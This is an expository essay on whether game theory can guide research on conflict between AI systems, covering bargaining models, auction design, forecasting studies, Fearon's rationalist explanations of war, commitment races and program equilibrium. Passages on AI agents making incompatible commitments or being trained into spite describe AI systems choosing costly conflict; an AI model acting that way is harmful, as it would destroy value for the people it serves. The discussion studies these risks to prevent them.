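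In general, if a dollar tomorrow is worth δ₁ today to the first proposer and δ₂ to the second, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If Bob were as patient as Ann, her share would fall to $52.63. If Bob were as impatient as before but made the first proposal, he would get $35.71.

AI conflict research inherits from this bargaining model an exact test for telling a credible threat from a bluff, a formula that anyone can check, and four decades of variations. It also inherits the model's idealised assumptions. Ann and Bob know exactly how patient the other is, and each can reason through an endless series of offers that nobody will ever make. With only one round, the same reasoning gives Ann nearly everything, but people in experiments regularly refuse small offers and go home with nothing. Ann and Bob also agree on the first day, so to model conflict a theorist has to add something,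 such as private information or an inability to keep promises.

### Markets with a designer

Game theory's best-known practical success is probably the sale of radio spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had given licences away through hearings and then by lottery, until Congress told it in 1993 to auction them. A licence for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring ones, so a company buying licences one at a time must guess what the later ones will cost. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising telephone companies, proposed selling all the licences at once over many rounds. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. A company that bids on too little loses the right to bid later, which stops bidders from waiting to see what others do. Charles Plott and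 his colleagues at Caltech tested the procedure with paid volunteers. The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten licences.

Elsewhere, good theory had not been enough to make an auction succeed. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by sealed-bid auction, with the winner paying the second-highest bid, a format with excellent theoretical properties. Few companies bid for some of the licences, and one that bid NZ$100,000 paid only NZ$6 because that was the second-highest bid.

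The American design had problems too, but the FCC could fix them. In an auction that began in 1996, U.S. West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed sure of winning. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to the Rochester licence and stopped bidding for it. The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of permitted amounts, so they could no longer hide messages in the figures.

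Economists succeeded in designing the FCC's auctions because the FCC could write the rules, make winners pay, and change the rules before the next sale. It also needed a design, because Congress had ordered it to hold auctions. Agent foundations never had a customer like that. Companies that run marketplaces for AI agents could be such customers for game theory. But if the AI systems of two hostile governments confront each other in a crisis, nobody may have the authority to set rules for both of them, and there may be no later chance to correct a mistake.

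### Forecasting conflicts that nobody designed

When no designer sets the rules, theorists have to predict what the parties will do under the existing ones. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested how well they do this using six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a dispute over American footballers' pay and a steel company's argument about a new plant. Participants read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a short list.

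Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent him 99 usable forecasts. Another 290 people, with no special knowledge, made 207 forecasts by unaided judgement. A further 933 people, most of them students, took roles and acted out the conflict in small groups, and Green treated each group's decision as its forecast. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were correct. It includes four sets of role-plays and many unaided judgements from earlier work by the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong.

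| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Footballers' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company policy | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **27** | **28** | **37** | **64** |

Green reported that game theorists did better than people using unaided judgement, but their whole lead comes from the drug company case. Without it, the game theorists average about 28%, unaided judgement 27% and chance 28%, while role-play still gets 61%. The economist Herbert Gintis suggested an explanation for the difference. He argued that people act like self-interested calculators in anonymous, market-like settings, but behave quite differently when they deal with each other directly. The drug company's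 board was deciding about consumers who were not present. This defence of game theory is awkward because it means the theorists did well where there was the least strategic interaction.

Green's experiment tested the judgment of game theorists more than it tested game theory. He asked the theorists how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the answers from 0 to 10 for signs that the theorist had applied the theory. The average rating was 2.2. Forecasts rated 3 or more were right 42% of the time and the others 37% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment provides little evidence about how well a carefully built model of each dispute would have done. It is better evidence that training in game theory doesn't give people good intuitions about how conflicts end. Theorists with more than ten years' experience were right 33% of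 the time, and those with less than five years' experience were right 39% of the time.

Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the design of Green's study favoured game theory and that its lead over unaided judgement might be illusory. The game theorists could skip conflicts, take as long as they liked and revise their answers. Green replied to his commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of their concerns threatened the case for preferring role-play.

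Green's choice of conflicts might still have put the game theorists at a disadvantage. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green 2004, published in a forecasting journal in 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists preferred to five from the earlier research. Across all eight, the game theorists' forecasts were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for students using unaided judgement and 62% for role-players. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports 45% for people who systematically compared a dispute with similar past ones.

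These are small samples of human disputes, and most of the theorists Green approached did not take part. Still, acting out a conflict was much more informative than thinking about it, even when the actors were students. AI researchers can do better, since they can often run the systems whose behaviour they want to predict.

Bueno de Mesquita's computer model, often called Policon, has a far better reported record. Experts on a political dispute supply information about the parties, and the program predicts how they will bargain and what the outcome will be. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow quote Stanley Feder of the CIA, who reported that the agency found the model accurate about 90% of the time, and that it was right every time its forecasts contradicted those of the intelligence community. Feder told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used it well over a thousand times.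 Bueno de Mesquita had also published some forecasts in advance, including one about who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, five years before Khomeini died.

A 90% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. If a government falls in one crisis out of ten, a forecaster who always predicts survival is right 90% of the time. The disagreements with the analysts are more impressive, because in those cases somebody well informed was wrong. Even so, outsiders can't easily check an intelligence agency's own tally. Bueno de Mesquita agreed in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that peer-reviewed settings are the best place to evaluate forecasting tools. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011) reports such a test of a newer model. The model outperformed its rivals in most comparisons on European Union decisions, although a critical variable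 had the same value in all but nine cases.

If the claims are right, strategic models can get more out of expert knowledge than the experts do, which would be a real answer to the charge of idealisation. But somebody still has to specify what each party wants and how much influence it has. Political analysts can do this for a parliament, whereas nobody yet knows these things about AI systems that do not exist.

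### Walt's attack and the replies

The best-known criticism of this kind of work is Walt's *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), which assessed recent mathematical research on international security. Walt found this work precise but thought it mostly restated other people's ideas in symbols. His most serious complaint was that too little of it was tested against evidence. By his count, four leading journals published 89 articles containing formal models between 1989 and 1998, and only 35 of them (39%) tested the model systematically.

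Some of the tests also disappointed Walt. *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, models states that compete for resources and know everything about each other. A threatened state can save itself by giving resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half of the total, when all the others must unite against it. Every state can foresee this, so wars never happen in the model. Walt observed that real states hardly ever give up resources on this scale, and that the book needed factors outside its model, such as the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, to explain why France and Germany did not become allies. A theorist of AI conflict could easily make a similar mistake by proving that rational agents would avoid a war and then having to explain the war as an exception.

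He found a subtler fault in *War and Reason* (1992), in which Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman tested a model with eight possible outcomes on 707 pairs of European states. For most hypotheses they checked only whether a particular outcome had occurred. If the model predicted negotiation and the result was war, the case still counted as a success in the test for acquiescence, because the model had correctly predicted that nobody would acquiesce. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answered that a later reanalysis had corrected the tests, and that the theory performed modestly at worst and well at best.

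Several other theorists replied to Walt. Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, took the same 40% or so as proof that formal theorists do care about evidence. He pointed out that two of the most influential works in the field, both non-mathematical, also lacked systematic tests. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, objected that Walt had singled out one method for criticism while claiming to defend variety. Powell's argument about the numbers is stronger than Walt's, because Walt gave no comparable count for non-mathematical work.

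The defenders' best argument was that formal models can expose hidden assumptions. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring game theory into nuclear strategy, had argued that two states could reason their way into war because each feared that the other was about to strike first. Powell showed that this argument depends on an unnoticed assumption, that neither state can end the crisis by giving up what is in dispute. If either can, nuclear war occurs in the model only by accident. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow cite this as the kind of gap that is easy to miss in ordinary prose. The result is relevant to research on whether AI systems might race to attack or commit first.

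None of this answers Walt's complaint about practical use. He thought formal theorists had been largely absent from the main security debates of the 1990s, and that policymakers could not tell which of their untested claims to believe. He feared an academic world that had become "an isolated community engaged solely in dialogue with itself". Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow offered Policon as a counterexample, and added that basic science often takes a long time to find its applications, as defenders of agent foundations also say. A discipline can have journals, professors and referees and still be cut off from the people who make decisions, so academic standing protects AI conflict research only from isolation within academia.

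### How much of the theory is mature

The argument from maturity also assumes that the mature parts of game theory are the ones that AI conflict research needs. Conitzer and Oesterheld, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, doubt this in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). They think game theory is the natural basis for making AI systems cooperate, but they argue that advanced AI calls for new work on the foundations of game theory.

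They begin with a case that existing theory handles well. Two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. People want it to be as good as possible, and each agent wants almost the same thing. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one, or plus 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, but either could get 9 by dropping to 5. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level until both choose 0, where each gets 2 and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. So two agents whose goals are nearly right can end up providing the worst possible service. Economists have known this game since 1994 as the Traveler's Dilemma.

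The standard remedy, repeated play, is also old. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other later for what it does now. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is stable if each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. But Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that a nuclear war happens only once. Repetition also makes a vast number of other outcomes stable, and they consider the choice among equilibria important and understudied.

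The harder cases arise from abilities that software has and people lack. An AI system may face a copy of itself, or a system trained in nearly the same way. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two will probably make the same choice. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect to happen given that one did it, therefore recommends cooperation. Causal decision theory recommends defection, just as it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since 1969. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that follows evidential decision theory, and work on that question is still preliminary.

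Simulation causes another difficulty. Suppose Ann can give Bob $10, which triples on the way, and Bob can then return as much as he likes. In the ordinary analysis, Bob keeps all $30, so Ann gives nothing. But if Bob is an AI agent, Ann may be able to run a copy of him first to see what he would do. When Bob holds the $30, he can't be sure he isn't the copy. If he is, returning $15 may persuade Ann to give the real Bob the money. How much he should return depends partly on how likely he thinks it is that he is a simulation, and game theory has no agreed way to work out that probability.

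Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the problem with the example of a car whose AI takes over in emergencies and remembers nothing afterwards. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency while they own the car, and half are bad and cause two. When the AI takes over, it could assign a probability of a half to its driver being good, because half of all drivers are good. It could also assign a third, because 100 good drivers and 100 bad ones cause 300 emergencies, and good drivers cause only 100 of them. Roughly speaking, an AI that assigns a third will make good decisions if it follows causal decision theory, and one that assigns a half will do so if it follows evidential decision theory. A designer therefore has to choose the probability and the decision theory together.

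Here the two programmes overlap, since these are also MIRI's questions about decision theory and embedded agency. Game theorists can avoid the difficulty by treating the designers as the players and the AI systems as programs the designers submit, so that ordinary equilibrium analysis applies. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss this approach at length but note that it leaves open how the agent itself should learn or reason, and cite "Embedded Agency" for comparison. They also want a theory of how the agent should do so, for both practical and theoretical reasons.

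Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper appeared at a leading AI conference, so these questions now have an academic audience that MIRI often lacked. Individual results bear on many of them, but Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that the agenda as a whole "has received little study so far". A researcher who wants to know how an AI system should bargain with its own copy, or with an opponent that can simulate it, will find better colleagues and referees than MIRI's researchers had in 2014. However, there is no equivalent of Rubinstein's theorem for these bargaining problems.

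## Whether strategic incentives depend on how an agent works inside

If strategic incentives came from the situation rather than the agent, AI conflict research could do without a theorem like Rubinstein's for every new bargaining problem. This argument is the most direct answer to the objection about idealisation, but it conflates three claims of very different strength.

### Payoffs, best responses and behaviour

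The claim that an agent's payoffs do not depend on its internals is the weakest, because payoffs in game theory depend on what the agent values, and its values are part of its internals. In a game of Chicken, for example, a machine that is indifferent to its own destruction loses nothing in a crash. The claim is nearly true if "payoffs" instead means material results, such as who ends up with a territory and how much of it a war destroys.

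An agent's internals can affect its best response, which is the action with the highest payoff given what the other players do. Finding the best response is mostly arithmetic once we know the agent's payoffs, its available actions and what it believes about the others, but its internals help determine all three. For example, a program that can make binding commitments has more actions to choose from than one that can't, and two systems with different training may expect different things of the same opponent.

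The strongest claim is that an agent's behaviour does not depend on its internals. This is true only if every agent finds and takes its best response. For example, a car programmed always to swerve will swerve even after the other driver has turned away, and so lose the point it would have gained by driving straight.

Predicting that two AI systems will fight, or that some mechanism will stop them, means predicting behaviour. The claim about payoffs is much easier to defend, but it can't support such a prediction on its own. The standard model of war shows how much we can infer from payoffs alone.

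### Why rational states would fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both sides know beforehand that war will be costly. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 10. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is therefore better for both than war.

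If the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon assumes that the parties can divide the stake finely and do not enjoy gambling with it, but he does not need to explain how they reason. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires showing what keeps them from reaching a bargain in this range, and Fearon found three possible answers.

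States may have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose B doesn't know whether A would win with probability 0.6 or 0.8. The stronger A expects 70 from war, so B can be sure of peace only by offering 70 and keeping 30. If B offers 50 instead, a weaker A accepts and B keeps 50. A stronger A refuses, and the war is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. The lower offer is better for B on average if the chance that A is stronger is below a half. A can't remove the risk of war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would announce the same thing.

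States may also be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose A and B must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything not yet divided. A would win with probability 0.2 this year and 0.9 next year, and war again costs each side 10. If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If B waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 20 next year, because A can then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting. That is at most 120 in total, so B attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B all 100 this year and 60 next year, since B would get 160 instead of an expected 150, and A would get 40 instead of an expected 30. But next year A would have no reason to hand over the 60, because it could expect more from fighting than the 40 it would keep.

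Fearon's remaining explanation, which he found less convincing, is that some stakes, such as a throne, can't be divided. But states can usually compensate each other in money or on other issues, and Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts without a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, extended the lottery idea. If A and B can't divide their stake, they can draw lots that give A all of it with probability 0.6. A then expects 60 and B expects 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But the loser of the draw may fight anyway, which makes this another commitment problem. Powell concluded that there are two rationalist explanations of war, not three. Clifton adapted the argument to AI by imagining that the parties agree to be bound by the outcome of a war run on a simulator they both trust.

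Powell also thought that his colleagues relied too much on private information to explain war. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength well. He argued that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much. If he is right, AI systems that could inspect each other perfectly might still fight when power is shifting quickly.

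Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same framework to a conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. Goldstein argues that failures of information and of commitment are both especially likely in such a conflict, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't interpret the systems' workings, and people and AI systems analyse information differently. He keeps Fearon's explanations but uses facts about how the systems work inside to judge how likely each one is.

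### A war inside the bargaining range

In the single dispute, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. If A insists on at least 65 and B will concede at most 55, they fight, and A gets 50 and B gets 30. This happens even though neither side has hidden information about strength, neither expects the balance of power to shift, and the stake can be divided.

Both positions are defensible. If B were certain that A would refuse anything below 65, B would do best to concede 65 and keep 35. If A were certain that B would never concede more than 55, A would do best to take 55. Each of these bargains is a Nash equilibrium, as is every other split in the range. The two fail to agree because A is playing the first equilibrium and B the second. From the payoffs, we can tell that an agreement was possible, but not what A will demand or B will concede.

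Powell mentions a related possibility, which Fearon had suggested to him privately, that some games have several equilibria, including some in which the players fight. Powell thought this was at best a weak explanation of war without a convincing theory of equilibrium selection. The war between A and B is even harder for the usual theory to explain. Either could have done better by giving way, so their strategies are not in equilibrium.

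*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes how separately trained AI agents could fail to cooperate. Two developers each train a population of agents until the agents behave in a way that is stable and, by some reasonable measure, fair. Many outcomes fit that description, so the two populations may settle on different ones, and agents that cooperate within their own population may then fail badly with agents from the other. Nobody can therefore judge how safe an agent will be in bargaining by examining that agent alone.

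Clifton also raises a less familiar problem about beliefs. Standard models of private information assume that all players start from a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to whatever some of them don't know. Fearon relies on a similar idea from the economist John Harsanyi, that two rational agents with the same information must hold the same beliefs. Fearon calls states that draw different conclusions from the same facts only boundedly rational, so he leaves their wars out of his analysis. AI systems that were trained differently could easily differ in this way.

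To illustrate the danger, suppose the target of a threat loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat, while others can only bluff. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that this threatener is bound is above 40%. A threatener that can bind itself believes the target puts the chance at 60%, so it commits, expecting the target to give in. But the target puts the chance at 20% and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. If they had shared a prior and both known it, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not committed.

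Clifton proposes that developers agree beforehand on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs, at least in the most dangerous encounters. Developers who could agree on everything might as well build one agent together, so the proposal is most useful where they can agree on only part of the design. If safety depends on choosing compatible agents, developers most need to get the agents' internals right.

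### What changes with the internals

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a sequence of posts by CLR researchers, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined the hope that sufficiently capable AI systems would avoid costly wars. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with broadly human abilities or better.) They call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. Systems that can make credible commitments and prove what they know can avoid some such conflicts. But they might not acquire these abilities in time, since adopting them could be risky while rivals are still competing for advantage, and proving how a complicated program will behave may take too much computation. These abilities also do not prevent a war like the one between A and B, who know everything relevant except each other's demands.

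How much an agent can safely reveal depends on what it can read in the other agent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. A hostile neighbour underestimates the army and demands too much. Inspectors could correct the mistake, but they would also discover the weak point. Suppose the neighbour gains 5 by a sneak attack on the right place and loses 10 by attacking the wrong one. It won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average, but it would attack after an inspection. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up at war.

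In simpler cases, being able to prove one's strength is enough, because strong countries open their gates and everyone infers that those that don't are weak. Here even a strong country has a reason to keep its gates closed. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals its private information only to another program that has committed not to exploit that information. They prove that agents with such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided that each agent expects at least what it could get if the others punished it as severely as possible and kept their own private information from it. This includes all the efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

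DiGiovanni and Clifton regard the theorem as an upper limit on cooperation, and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires. They also assume a common prior, though Clifton had warned that separately built agents would not have one by default. Equilibrium selection also becomes harder in one respect, because agents with these abilities have a great many equilibria to choose from.

A newer model makes far fewer assumptions about the agents. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, before bargaining begins, each agent can restrict how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. The second starts once each agent knows which bargaining program the other has committed to. The programs then state their demands and what they will do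 if the demands clash. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility, follow a particular decision theory or predict each other accurately, so the model does not imply that they will play a Nash equilibrium.

Agents able to read each other's programs can still make incompatible demands, because looking first can leave an agent worse off. Suppose B looks at A's program before choosing its own, and A is programmed to demand 69 from anyone who has looked. B then does best to accept the remaining 31, since war is worth only 30. If B instead commits without looking to concede at most 55, it gets 45 if A gives way and 30 if they fight. This is better than 31 on average if A gives way more than one time in fifteen. A can make the same calculation about looking at B's program, with 51 in place of 31, and gets the same answer. If both commit without looking, the result is a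 commitment race that ends in war.

Intelligent agents might reach equilibrium by learning to predict each other. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions on their initial beliefs, players who meet repeatedly and learn from experience come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. But two AI systems may meet in a crisis only once. What A knows about B from ordinary commercial dealings may be a poor guide to B's behaviour when the stakes are far higher, and by the argument above, each may prefer not to find out more.

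Two agents with nearly identical decision procedures could do better if both follow evidential decision theory, since each could expect the other to choose the same fair split, like the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But two systems can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. They may have different evidence, describe the problem differently or calculate with different shortcuts, and any of these differences could lead one to demand 65 while the other concedes only 55.

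DiGiovanni's model therefore covers more kinds of agents than a model that assumes perfect rationality, but it supports fewer predictions about what any of them will do. To predict whether B will commit without looking, we need to know how likely B thinks A is to give way, and that belief depends on how B works inside. DiGiovanni also leaves out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, and developers' choices, though he does not expect the first two to change which remedies look most promising.

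The agents' internals can even remove the bargaining range. Fearon's agents care only about their own results. Suppose instead that each agent subtracts from its own result *s* times the other's result, so that *s* measures spite. War is then worth 50 − 30*s* to A, and a split that gives A an amount *x* is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) to it. A now prefers peace only if *x* is above (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*), and B prefers peace only if *x* is below (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*). When *s* is one half, the range shrinks to between about 56.7 and 63.3. When *s* is 1, both limits are 60 and no range is left. When *s* is above 1, each side prefers war to any split the other would accept.

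Clifton and colleagues treat spite as a separate route to conflict, since a war that looks ruinous to people may not be bad by the standards of the systems fighting it. Better commitments and more openness would not stop two agents that want to fight. Clifton and colleagues therefore recommend research into how training could produce spite, and suggest that fairly crude changes to what a system trains on might prevent it.

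### Random traders and rejected offers

Two well-known lines of economic experiment test how much rules and payoffs can explain when players are not ideally rational. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published the more encouraging result in "Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders" (1993). They ran five small markets with business students, then replaced the students with programs that made random bids and offers between 1 and 200. The programs did not learn, remember or try to make a profit.

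With no further rules, the random traders often made losing trades, and in the worst market they achieved only about half of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder then stopped the programs from buying above their value or selling below their cost. With this rule, the programs achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains, about as much as the students. Any trade between a buyer who values an item at 100 and a seller whose cost is 60 creates a gain of 40, whatever the price, and traders whose bids failed could try again. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such a market comes largely from its structure.

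This supports the idea that a theory of the situation can succeed where a theory of the agent would fail, but the result concerns only the total gain. Individual profits were further from the theoretical prediction with random traders than with students. Later work by the computer scientist Dave Cliff also showed that, with some patterns of supply and demand, human traders' prices approach the equilibrium price but random traders' prices do not. The division of the gains, which is what A and B fight about, depends more on who is trading than the total does.

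The market rules also matter because they let random traders try again after a failed offer. Suppose A and B are random traders with one chance to agree. A demands a random amount between 50 and 100, B demands a random amount between 30 and 100, and they fight if the demands add up to more than 100. Neither will accept less than war is worth to it, so they obey the same kind of restriction as Gode and Sunder's programs, but they reach a bargain only about 6% of the time. If a failed attempt did no harm and they could try 50 times, they would agree about 95% of the time. In a crisis where one failure is irreversible, peace depends on how the agents choose their demands.

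The ultimatum game is Rubinstein's bargaining game cut to a single round, with no counteroffers. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, and economists have repeated it many times. Proposers usually offer between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time.

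The pattern also varies between groups facing the same rules. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered 26% of the stake on average and responders refused almost no offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published a version for chimpanzees in 2007, in which responders accepted nearly any offer above zero.

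These results count against the claim about behaviour and against a simple form of the claim about best responses. Suppose a proposer has 100 to divide. Offering 20 to someone who refuses half the time leaves the proposer with 40 on average, while offering 40, which the responder will almost certainly accept, leaves nearly 60. Against a chimpanzee, the lower offer is better. The proposer's best response therefore depends on how the responder works inside, even if the proposer cares only about money.

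Game theorists reasonably answer that the experimenters' money is not the responder's true payoff. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people also dislike having less than others. If a responder is offered *s* out of 100, where *s* is below 50, accepting is worth *s* − α(100 − 2*s*) to them, where α measures the strength of that dislike. They refuse anything below 100α/(1 + 2α), which is 25 if α is one half and 40 if α is 2. With the right values of α, most refusals are best responses. But this answer makes the payoffs depend on the agent's internals, and someone then has to measure α for each kind of agent. A defender of AI conflict research who gives the same answer can no longer claim that payoffs are independent of internals.

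### The resemblance to coherence arguments

Agent foundations had its own argument that how an agent works inside would not matter much. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Someone can sell it one swap after another until it has its original fruit back and is three pennies poorer. In "Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities" (2017), Yudkowsky used cases like this to argue that an agent that avoids such waste will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Since advanced AI systems would presumably waste little, a theory of ideal agents ought to describe them approximately, however they were built.

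The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised this coherence argument in 2018, pointing out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function may refer to whole histories of the world. A robot that only twitches is coherent if it values histories in which it twitches. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can lack a preference between many pairs of options and still avoid exploitation, as long as it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. Coherence alone is therefore little help in predicting what a system will want or do.

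The argument that AI systems will not fight because war wastes 20 out of 100 looks very similar. It also assumes that capable agents do not waste value, and tries to predict their behaviour without examining how they work inside. The similarity is partly due to a shared origin. The standard theorem behind expected utility comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that founded game theory. On this view, independence from internals makes the two programmes more alike and supports the pessimistic argument from the record of agent foundations.

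The best reply is that bargaining theory can be useful without predicting how every advanced AI will behave. The coherence argument works only if different systems converge on one kind of mind, whereas Fearon's bargaining range requires only that agents care mostly about their own share and that war would use up or destroy something they value. The theory identifies what else could prevent agreement: hidden strength, promises nobody can enforce, spite, incompatible demands and different priors. Developers choose many of these features of their systems, and could use the theory to choose them well.

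I find no comparable use in the bare coherence argument, which gives a developer nothing specific to measure or change. But the reply works only for a more modest research programme than its defenders sometimes describe. The payoffs imply that A and B should settle between 50 and 70. Researchers must test the systems to learn that one will insist on 65 and another will concede only 55, and the developers must be willing to change them.

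## Results on commitment that both programmes share

The two programmes are hardly separate in their work on commitment. Game theorists began one line of results, researchers around MIRI extended it, and AI conflict researchers now build on it. People who use the record of agent foundations to forecast how AI conflict research will fare treat the programmes as separate cases, but no analogy is needed here. Whatever has kept AI developers from using these shared results counts against both programmes.

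### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each player gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

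In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and cannot punish each other later. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described an equivalent program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz.

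CliqueBot is fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, or one writes in Python and the other in C++, the texts don't match and both programs defect. Two groups of people who all want to cooperate could end up in permanent conflict because they wrote their programs differently. They could give each program a list of approved texts, but then they would have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and the programs could not recognise any others. Having each program run the other to see what it does would not work either, because the first would run the second, which would run the first, and neither would finish.

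### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced comparing programs' texts with searching for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is reliable, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

FairBot also cooperates with FairBot. This is less obvious, because each program cooperates only after proving that the other will, so one would expect both to find no proof and defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement *P* in the system's language. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", then it can prove *P*. In this case, *P* is the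 statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If a proof of *P* existed, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The third step uses Löb's theorem, which can seem surprising but has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *L* is provable, and from these two results it can prove *P*. By the second step above, *P* is then true. The system has therefore shown that if *L* is provable, then *P* is true. This is equivalent to *L*, so the system has proved *L*, and *P* follows.

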